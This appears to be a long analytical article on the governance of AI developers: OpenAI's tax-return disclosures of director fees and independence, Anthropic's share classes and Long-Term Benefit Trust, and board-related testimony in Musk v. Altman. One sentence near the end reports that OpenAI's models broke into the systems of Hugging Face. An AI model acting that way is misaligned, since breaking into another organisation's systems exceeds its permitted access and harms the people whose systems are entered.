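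The directors also controlled the companies that paid them. The nonprofit owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the rest of the for-profit group, and the nonprofit's directors elected one another. If a manager had threatened to cut off the fees, the board could have overruled or dismissed that manager. Listed companies also pay their directors, and few people see that alone as a problem.

OpenAI's case is different because its directors were supposed to put a charitable mission ahead of the business. If they decided the mission required shutting the business down, they would also lose their fees. A fee of $140,000 is probably too small to sway most of these directors on a decision that large, but it does give them a reason to keep the business going.

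The pay columns do not always show which organisation actually paid. On its 2023 return, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit paid $50,000 to Clark and $3,720 to Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days after Altman's dismissal. But OpenAI reported no spending on officers' pay on the same return, and noted in Schedule O that a related organisation had "paid or reimbursed" these sums.

### How OpenAI judged its directors' independence

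OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent at the end of 2024. The exception was presumably Altman, the only one who worked there. OpenAI evidently decided that directors' fees did not stop anyone from counting as independent. The reported hours are consistent with that decision. If the directors did no work for the related organisations, OpenAI could treat the money as pay for serving on the nonprofit's board, even though it came from a subsidiary.

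OpenAI did not explain in the return how the directors' fees were set or who approved them. The questions on Form 990 about how a nonprofit sets pay cover its chief executive and other officers, but not its directors. OpenAI wrote that its compensation committee had set Altman's pay in an earlier year. On Schedule J, it answered "no" to questions about whether anyone listed had received pay that depended on revenue or net earnings, or any other payment that wasn't fixed.

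OpenAI described a more formal process for handling conflicts of interest in 2024 than in earlier years. For 2023, it wrote that the nonprofit's secretary reminded directors of the conflict policy each year and answered their questions. For 2024, it added that directors filled in a disclosure form and that the audit committee oversaw the process. On its 2020 return, OpenAI said its documents were available on request, but by 2023 it was releasing only what the law required, so outsiders can't easily judge the conflict policy itself.

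OpenAI filed no Schedule L for 2024 either, but its absence is weak evidence that directors had no business ties to OpenAI. The schedule covers the nonprofit's own dealings with insiders, and the nonprofit did little except make grants. A contract between a director's company and OpenAI's for-profit arm would not appear there, even though it could affect whether the director counts as independent.

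Some of the nonprofit's grants went to universities with ties to its directors. In 2024 it gave $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter is a professor, and $518,000 to Harvard, where Summers taught. Both grants were for research on keeping very capable AI systems under control. Neither went to a director personally, and OpenAI gave similar amounts to other universities, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. The return doesn't date individual grants, so the Carnegie Mellon money may have gone out before Kolter joined the board in August.

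Grants like these don't affect a director's independence on Form 990, unless the director controls the organisation that receives them. A Delaware court might give them more weight, as one did with the donations to Stanford in *Oracle*.

### Missing information about equity

The biggest gap in the returns is the value of equity. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reported that three people on its pay list held profits interests issued by a related organisation. A profits interest gives its holder a share of a partnership's future growth. If the partnership sold all its assets on the day of the grant, the holder would receive nothing, so OpenAI could report a liquidation value of $0.

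Reported pay of zero can leave out a lot of money. Suppose a partnership worth $100 billion grants someone 0.01% of any growth above that value. The pay columns for that year would show nothing for the grant, but the interest would be worth $10 million if the partnership later doubled in value.

Schedule J's instruction for arrangements like this is to "list the persons and provide the applicable amounts," but OpenAI gave neither names nor amounts. The holders were probably employees, because OpenAI noted that the interests generally vest through continued service. Apart from Altman, exactly three OpenAI employees are listed with a salary on both returns: Brockman, Clark and Sutskever. But that match may be a coincidence, and nothing on the returns rules out that a holder was an outside director.

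Unlike a proxy statement, Form 990 also does not list directors' shareholdings. If a director bought a stake in OpenAI, directly or through an investment fund, the pay columns would not show it. The returns can therefore show that OpenAI's outside directors earned no cash fees in a given year, but not that they had no financial interest in the company.

### Pay since the restructuring

Form 990 data also arrives late. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that OpenAI had completed its restructuring, which left the Foundation with a stake worth about $130 billion. Altman signed the 2024 return 20 days later. Throughout the public argument over the restructuring, the latest return available to outsiders was for 2023, and it showed that the board was unpaid.

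The 2025 return was due no later than 16 November 2026. It does not appear to have been online by early December, though anyone can ask the Foundation for a copy. It should show the first full year of fees for Nakasone and Kolter, and anything OpenAI Group paid directors in the last two months of 2025. It should also reflect that Simo, whom OpenAI counted as independent at the end of 2024, took an executive job there in 2025.

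The returns up to 2024 cannot show whether directors own shares in OpenAI Group, because the company only took its present form in October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed this elsewhere, or to have published its directors' current fees.

Pay for David Vélez and Robin Vince, who became directors in July 2026, will first appear on the Foundation's 2026 return, which it can file as late as November 2027. If OpenAI lists its shares in the first half of 2027, as expected, its registration statement would probably disclose their pay earlier.

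The tax returns could also become less informative. After the restructuring, some commentators suggested that the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation, a type of charity that files a different return, Form 990-PF. That form has no column for pay from related organisations, so none of the $971,226 that outside directors received in 2024 would have appeared in its pay table. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. If she is right, the Foundation will keep filing the more detailed form.

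## What securities filings show about Anthropic and the listed companies

Going public required Anthropic to disclose its directors' pay for the first time. Under SEC rules, the company must report in its registration statement what each outside director received in the last full financial year. It must also name the directors its board considers independent and describe any dealings above $120,000 in which a director or a close relative has a material interest.

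Anthropic amended its S-1 and issued a final prospectus in November. Coverage of these documents has focused on share classes, chip contracts and the money raised. No figures for outside directors' fees, share awards or any yearly cap appear to have circulated, nor have the board's findings on independence. The evidence on who chooses the directors and who could pressure them is much better.

An S-1 filed in October 2026 covers directors' pay for 2025, so its pay table leaves out Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who joined the board in 2026. In October they were the only two members of the safety and risk committee, which made them the directors with the most direct responsibility for checking on dangerous models. Their pay should become public by about the end of April 2027, when Anthropic has to report directors' pay for 2026.

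### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the differences between them determine who can appoint or remove a director. The table is based on the cover pages of Anthropic's S-1 and Lichtenberg's account of the filing. The "general vote" is the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
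| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. A co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders' company uses that vote. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders' extra votes were meant to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders.

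A majority of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are the only founders on the board, and they would need at least two of the other five to decide how the share votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

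### Who elects each director

The IPO changed who elects some of the directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer, used the company's charter to work out who had elected each director as of 7 October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the arrangement in the final prospectus.

| Seats | Director on 7 October 2026 | Elected before the IPO by | Elected since the IPO by |
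|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common shares | General vote |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred shares | General vote |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |

Razavi's position changed the most. She is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic, and until the IPO she answered to other investors. Her seat is now filled by the general vote, in which the founders' company has a majority. The founders can therefore grant or refuse her another term, and she oversees two of them as executives.

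The Trust's directors don't depend on the founders' votes in this way, but the Trust has had trouble keeping its majority. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up most of the board. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders.

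According to loops, the charter at that time allowed the chief executive to break a tie between the two groups, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The Trust had the right to a majority throughout, but because a seat was empty, for more than four months its directors could not outvote the others on most questions unless they won someone over.

According to a chart in Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats also has an "additional approval requirement", but the chart doesn't identify who has to approve. If that person or group could keep the seat empty, the Trust would choose only three of six directors.

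### A controlled company with two centres of power

Anthropic stated on the cover of its S-1 that it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company usually has an owner who can elect the whole board, but Anthropic's founders can fill only three of its seven seats.

Anthropic may not need Nasdaq's exemption for the board as a whole. In early October, two of its six directors were executives. If the other four meet Nasdaq's independence test, most of the board is already independent.

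The exemptions would make more difference on committees. They would allow Dario Amodei to sit on the committee that sets executives' pay, for instance, or on the Nominating and Governance Committee. The nominating committee matters more than usual here because, according to Zinner, the trustees must notify it before they appoint a new trustee. This gives the committee a chance to object, but not a veto.

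Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, also chairs the board. Many American companies have an executive as chair, and Nasdaq allows it, but it means that outside directors will usually raise concerns about management in a meeting that an executive runs.

### What a change in the share price would cost

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. At that price, the median S&P 500 stock award for an outside director, $190,000, would equal about 2,300 shares. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the award's value by $19,000.

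Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the same fall would cost Dario and Daniela Amodei about $2 billion each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still lose about $400 million on the 20% they plan to keep.

If Anthropic's outside directors are paid like those at other large companies, they have far less financial reason than the founders to protect the share price. The comparison may not hold for directors who joined while Anthropic was private, because start-ups often give a new director a single large grant of shares or options, and Anthropic's value has risen very quickly. It was $965 billion at a funding round in May (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the offer price implies a value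 of roughly $1.4 trillion.

A director who received shares in May would have gained perhaps 40% on them by November. The pay table would not include that gain, so the list of shareholdings is a better guide to what a director could lose.

Charitable giving doesn't necessarily reduce the founders' influence, either, because a founder may keep the right to vote donated shares. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

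### The outside directors' other ties

Hastings co-founded Netflix and ran it for more than 25 years. When the Trust appointed him, Anthropic mentioned his earlier service on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft and his recent $50 million gift to Bowdoin College. That gift equals about 150 years of total pay for a typical S&P 500 director. An ordinary board fee seems very unlikely to affect how Hastings votes.

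His former board seats don't count against him under Nasdaq's independence test, which covers ties to Anthropic itself. Facebook's parent, Meta, competes with Anthropic, and Microsoft is now an Anthropic shareholder. A past directorship at either could weaken his independence or give him useful experience, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

Narasimhan runs Novartis, so Nasdaq's business dealings test applies to him. The test would matter if Novartis were a large customer of Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. The test's 5% threshold would then be about $3.4 billion. Narasimhan could still count as independent if Novartis spent $3 billion a year on Anthropic's models, which no drug company is likely to do.

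The more realistic worry is that a drug company might want early access to a powerful biology model that the safety and risk committee may have to consider too dangerous to release. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, even a purchase far too small to affect the Nasdaq test could create a conflict, and it would be sensible for Narasimhan to stay out of the decision about release.

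When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, he was a director of the Council on Foreign Relations and of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing fusion power. AI developers need large amounts of electricity, so a fusion company could one day be a supplier. Under Nasdaq's test, even a very large contract between the two companies would not count against Liddell's independence if his only role at the fusion company was a board seat.

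Razavi has the plainest financial tie. Spark Capital makes money if Anthropic's shares rise, and a venture capitalist's share of the profits on a successful investment can be many times a director's fee. Nasdaq's independence test doesn't count shareholdings against a director. An investor may be very willing to challenge management over wasteful spending, but when a safety delay would lower the share price, Razavi's financial interest aligns with the founders'.

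Kreps may have left the board because of a conflict, as loops presumes, but this is a guess. Outsiders learn little from a resignation unless the director explains it.

### Suppliers and lenders

Several of Anthropic's largest shareholders also sell it computing power. According to Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the IPO and Google owned 13.4%. Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which may count only some of its shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a TSMC subsidiary bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO.

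All of these shares are Class N, so the suppliers cannot use them to elect directors. No outside director owes a seat to Amazon or Google, which protects directors' independence better than at an ordinary company, where a holder of 14% would expect to be consulted about the board.

The suppliers have other ways to influence a board's decisions, though. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion share purchase counted towards its existing commitments and left another $10 billion available, subject to conditions. If the directors held back a profitable model and Anthropic missed a revenue target as a result, it could lose some of that money. This pressure would apply even to an unpaid director who owned no shares.

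The strength of the financial pressure on Anthropic's board depends on how badly the company needs the money. Its contracts commit it to about $900 billion of spending over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale, so the board could probably afford to lose some revenue for the sake of safety for the next year or so. That will be harder later if the spending commitments grow faster than sales. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

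### How the Trust insulates its trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees whose arrangements should leave them free to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company repeated when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026).

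Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term, which Zinner notes can be renewed any number of times. Neither management nor shareholders vote on renewals. A trustee who displeases Dario Amodei can therefore stay as long as the other trustees are content, which may protect trustees' independence at least as much as the ban on owning shares.

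Reliable figures for trustees' pay are hard to find. Trustees hold no shares, so they would gain nothing from a risky release that raised Anthropic's share price by 10%, while each founder would gain about $2 billion on paper.

A large cash fee could still make trustees cautious. If they earned several hundred thousand dollars a year for part-time work, one who lives on an academic salary might hesitate to start a fight that could end the arrangement. Trustees would have less to fear from management than from their fellow trustees, who decide on renewals. But a group that chooses its own members can become complacent, and no outside body votes on the trustees' performance.

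The ban on equity also ends when a trustee leaves. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Senior jobs at AI developers usually come with a lot of equity. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee, and Anthropic may simply have wanted someone it knew and respected. But the remaining trustees can now see that a well-paid job in management is possible, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives.

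Fidji Simo's move from OpenAI's board to an executive job was a similar case. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and working for Anthropic would deal with the problem fairly easily.

### Whether the Trust has enough power

Critics of the Trust worry more about the limits on its trustees' power than about their motives. The trustees' main formal power is to elect and remove the Class T directors. They have no vote on other matters put to shareholders, and they don't decide whether to release a model.

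Before the IPO, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, loops found. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. If the leaders ignore the advice, the trustees can only replace directors and hope that the new ones vote differently.

That remedy is slow, and it depends on directors who, unlike the trustees, may own shares. The trustees can choose directors carefully, but they can't vote in their place.

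In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is consistent with the S-1's description of Class E shares, which go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". The Trust's future is probably one of those matters. The seriousness of the threat would depend on how large a majority is required. If nearly every employee had to agree, the founders could use the power only in an extreme case. A bare majority would be much easier to assemble, particularly among people whose savings are mostly in Anthropic shares.

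Before the IPO, outsiders could not be sure what rules governed the Trust. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Trust's shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only if the Trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. Any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might have limited whom the Trust could appoint.

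If Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, the Trust is much better protected against outside investors than against the founders. Outside investors can't muster a majority of the general vote without the founders, so they would struggle to remove the Trust over, say, a delayed product. This is the main safety argument for the founders' extra votes. But the founders include the two most senior executives, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to check. In a serious dispute with them, the Trust could face the only group able to organise its removal.

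The founders might be more cautious than the other shareholders, in which case their control would help the Trust's directors put safety ahead of revenue. But that would be a reason to trust only these founders, and their successors may not be as cautious. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the Class F share will then lapse while the Trust continues to elect most of the board.

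Who the trustees are will matter more at that point. Mowshowitz also criticizes the Trust for looking like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Its four current members have strong reputations in other fields. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke is an economist, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees.

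A trustee may not need to understand how to test a model, because the job is to pick good directors and notice when they are failing. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone at running an institution that has to resist short-term pressure. But a trustee who can't judge a technical safety argument will have to rely on someone who can, and many of the best-informed people work for Anthropic.

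### Control at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

At some listed companies with large AI businesses, management can decide who keeps a board seat, while at others it can't. This section includes Microsoft because it is a major shareholder in OpenAI and now also owns part of Anthropic.

| Company | Who can decide board elections | Is that the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have about half the votes | No |
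| Anthropic | The co-founders' company for three seats, the Trust for four | No, but the chief executive is one of the seven co-founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
| Microsoft | No single shareholder | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Yes |

Meta and SpaceX are the clearest cases of directors being paid with the consent of the person they are meant to oversee. An outside director who earned $325,000 a year at either company would be in that position. A Microsoft director on the same pay would have to worry about a much larger and more scattered group of shareholders, who rarely vote a director out. The same pay therefore carries a different risk in each situation, though neither situation determines how a director will behave.

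The four directors elected by Anthropic's Trust are unusual because neither executives nor ordinary shareholders vote on their seats. They still depend on the other directors for their pay, because the board sets it together. If the board split evenly on pay, the chief executive could cast the deciding vote, unless the conflict-of-interest exception applied.

Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price, so an Alphabet director who owns Alphabet shares has an indirect stake in a company that competes with Google DeepMind. Microsoft directors who own Microsoft shares have similar indirect stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A table of directors' pay would list their stock awards as Alphabet or Microsoft shares, and an investor would have to read the companies' other disclosures to see that part of the value depends on a rival AI developer.

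## What was said under oath about money and the board

In April and May 2026, lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned OpenAI's executives and directors for three weeks, and they could ask about much more than tax returns and securities filings require. Several witnesses gave a value for their OpenAI shares, in one case about $30 billion. But no witness appears to have said what any director earned for serving on the board.

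Court reports give no director's fee for Zico Kolter, Bret Taylor, Shivon Zilis, Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley, who all testified in person or by video, or for Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI's tax returns therefore still seem to be the only public source for these fees. Neither side had much reason to ask about them. Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had made billions from a charity, and a fee of $140,000 would have added little to that argument.

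### How the case ended

Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

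The court therefore never decided whether Altman had misled OpenAI's board, or whether anyone had made money improperly. The testimony is still useful, but some of it is much more reliable than the rest. An admission that hurts the witness's own side is probably true, especially when the opposing lawyers hold emails that could expose a false answer. A witness's account of their own good conduct is less convincing. Lawyers mostly ask about what might help their clients, so a subject's absence from the testimony proves little.

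### Executives' stakes in OpenAI

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, got Brockman to acknowledge a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion, in which he had invested none of his own money, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) puts the stake at "almost $30 billion", while *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* puts it at more than $20 billion and perhaps up to $30 billion. Its value is hard to state precisely because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange.

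Directors' fees are tiny compared with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI. If the company's value changes by 1%, that stake gains or loses $300 million, enough to pay all eight outside directors for about 250 years at the 2024 rates in OpenAI's tax return. Brockman was a director until November 2023, so for years the board included someone with a very large interest in the growth of the for-profit side.

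Ilya Sutskever, who also sat on the board until that month, testified that he had a stake worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. OpenAI's tax return for 2023 listed his salary but gave no value for any equity, so a reader of the return could have missed the stake.

Molo also brought up a payment that came from Altman rather than OpenAI. In August 2017, Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, told Musk by email that Altman had given Brockman a $10 million deal, and that he expected this to give Brockman "greater allegiance toward Sam." Brockman denied hiding the arrangement but agreed that Musk hadn't known about it, KTVU reported. Six years later, both men were on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, and Brockman did not vote for the dismissal. Birchall's prediction may have been right, but Brockman had many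 other reasons to support Altman, so the money may have had little to do with it. Still, the episode shows that one board member can have a large financial tie to another that would not appear in the pay columns of a tax return.

### Altman's answer to the Senate

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in the company. His statement about pay was broadly accurate, since OpenAI's tax returns show that he earned little for a chief executive.

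Molo challenged the part about equity. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman had not told the senators about his indirect interest in OpenAI through another company. Altman confirmed at the trial that he holds this interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither report gives its size.

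Altman's statement to the Senate may have been literally true, because he owned no OpenAI shares directly. But it left out his indirect interest, which would have mattered to a senator who wanted to know whether he would profit from OpenAI's success. How much the omission matters depends on the size of that interest. If it is a small part of Altman's wealth, it probably had little effect on his decisions.

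OpenAI's old board also thought Altman had not been candid about a formal position he had held in OpenAI's start-up fund. Field and Lopatto (2026), in The Verge's live blog of the trial, described this as a primary reason for his dismissal. Altman testified that he held the position temporarily for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that he never received any money from the fund.

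### Zilis's ties to Musk

Zilis's testimony is the clearest example of a relationship mattering more than pay. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered her a job as chief operating officer. She declined but offered to advise the organisation unpaid for ten hours a week, according to Local News Matters. She later worked for Musk at Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX.

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk told her to stay close and said he would try to hire three or four people away from OpenAI. Two years later, Zilis joined the board at Altman's invitation. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job as a director, and she answered "Certainly not" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis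 Testifies in OpenAI Trial*).

It is hard to know how much weight to give that denial. The 2018 text shows that she was willing to pass on information before she became a director, but it doesn't show what she did afterwards. She had reasons to favour Musk's side, since she was originally a plaintiff in the case and Musk's lawyers represented her. Some of her answers also differed from those in her earlier deposition. But she voted for OpenAI's deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and Musk built much of his case on the 2023 deal. A director who simply followed his wishes might have voted against it.

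Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021 and agreed with him to keep his paternity secret. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, only after a news outlet said it was about to publish the story. Brockman testified that she had previously described her relationship with Musk as platonic. Some directors then wanted her to leave the board, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them to let her stay.

Altman called the decision to keep Zilis on the board "a close call", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog. He said he valued her advice and also wanted to stay on friendly terms with Musk. She had advised him on how to avoid public attacks from Musk. Her tie to Musk, which compromised her independence, was therefore also useful to Altman, the chief executive she was supposed to oversee. She did not leave until 2023, when Musk was starting his own AI company.

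OpenAI appears to have counted Zilis as independent on its tax return for 2022. That may have been correct under the form's rules, because they cover family ties to people who work for the nonprofit or do business with it, and Musk had left OpenAI four years earlier. Her $75,000 fee that year seems very unlikely to have influenced her as much as having children with Musk, a potential competitor who also employed her.

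Her testimony may also help explain the $200,000 that OpenAI paid her in 2020. She is listed on that year's tax return as working ten hours a week, the same number she had once offered to work as an unpaid adviser. Perhaps she kept advising OpenAI after joining its board and began to be paid for it. This is only a guess, because the coverage doesn't mention anyone asking her about the payment.

### Kolter's two delays

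Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that other releases had been delayed because it asked for more information before finishing its review. Kolter also said that nobody at OpenAI had objected when the committee used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the restructuring's critics that quotes the trial transcript.

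OpenAI was paying Kolter as a director in 2024, so the fee evidently didn't make him unwilling to slow the company down, at least if he was among those who wanted the delays. But he didn't say in his testimony which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. A two-day delay for extra tests would mean much less than a two-month delay that let a competitor release first.

The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority even when they disagreed with it, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers didn't mind. Kolter was a defence witness, and both he and OpenAI benefited from the impression that his committee worked well. He also told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, which is a matter of opinion. The two formal requests are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's records would contradict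 him if he had invented them.

Kolter testified two months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so his testimony can't show how well the committee handled the events that led to the break-in.

### Schizer on what a nonprofit board should do

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit boards. He had also spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's directors should oversee its managers and leave the daily work to them. He said that one of the directors' most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that they may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

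Molo then asked Schizer to assume certain facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. In his opinion, OpenAI's nonprofit had given up a lot of value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and its 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return.

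These opinions depend on assumptions, and the court never decided whether those assumptions were true. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Schizer knew little about AI and couldn't value OpenAI's technology. They also asked him what part of its mission OpenAI couldn't afford to pursue when the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. OpenAI called its own academic experts, including Daniel Hemel of New York University, who said that for-profit affiliates were normal at large nonprofits.

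The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. That implies 200 to 250 hours of work. Expert witnesses are usually paid, and Schizer said the hourly rate was his normal one for consulting, so the fee is a weak reason to dismiss his evidence. By comparison, the OpenAI directors who received $140,000 for a reported 260 hours in 2024 earned less than half as much as Schizer for slightly more time.

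### The dismissal of Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI directors Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist at the time, voted to dismiss Altman.

According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about them for around a year. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors rather than the full board, which would have included Altman and Brockman.

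McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She also said that Altman had failed to give the board complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products.

Altman disputed this account. He testified that he had not tried to deceive the board, and blamed misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all had an interest in justifying what they had done. But Zilis made the complaint about information more credible. She had left the board months earlier and sent Altman a supportive text after his dismissal, yet she independently said that the whole board had been extremely concerned to learn of ChatGPT's release so late.

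The board told Altman of its decision to remove him by video call on Friday 17 November. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive of OpenAI. Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Sutskever himself signed the petition to bring Altman back.

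Altman returned after five days. He testified that one of his main conditions was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### Whether small fees made a difference

One view is that low pay frees directors to object because they have little to lose. This fits Toner and McCauley well, since neither had board income at stake and Toner's job at Georgetown University didn't depend on OpenAI.

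McCauley had been an unpaid director since 2018 and Toner since 2021, so their lack of pay can't explain why they acted when they did. The new factor was Sutskever's evidence. He also seems to have had the most money at risk of the four who voted for the dismissal. He left OpenAI in 2024, so by the time of the vote he presumably held, or had rights to, much of the stake that is now worth $7 billion. If financial interest decided such votes, he should have been the least likely of the four to start the process.

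Sutskever changed his mind within days, once OpenAI seemed likely to collapse. He said he hadn't wanted the company to be destroyed. He may have been worried about his shares, his colleagues or his years of work, and we can't tell which from his testimony.

Low pay might instead leave directors with too little reason to spend time on the job. At Schizer's hourly rate, a fee of $140,000 would pay for less than two hours a week. The board's poor preparation in 2023 gives this view some support. The directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, reviewed the two men's personnel files, or consulted Microsoft. Murati wanted Altman back partly because she didn't trust the board's process. If the board had spent more time on the decision, it might have had a fuller explanation ready for employees.

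However, the directors may have acted quickly and secretly for a different reason. Altman was popular and well connected, and he could have organised support before the vote if he had heard about their plans. A larger fee would not have helped Toner learn that ChatGPT was about to launch, because that information had to come from managers. Money for staff might have helped more. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, so for most of its recent history its part-time directors had no full-time staff of their own to check what managers told them.

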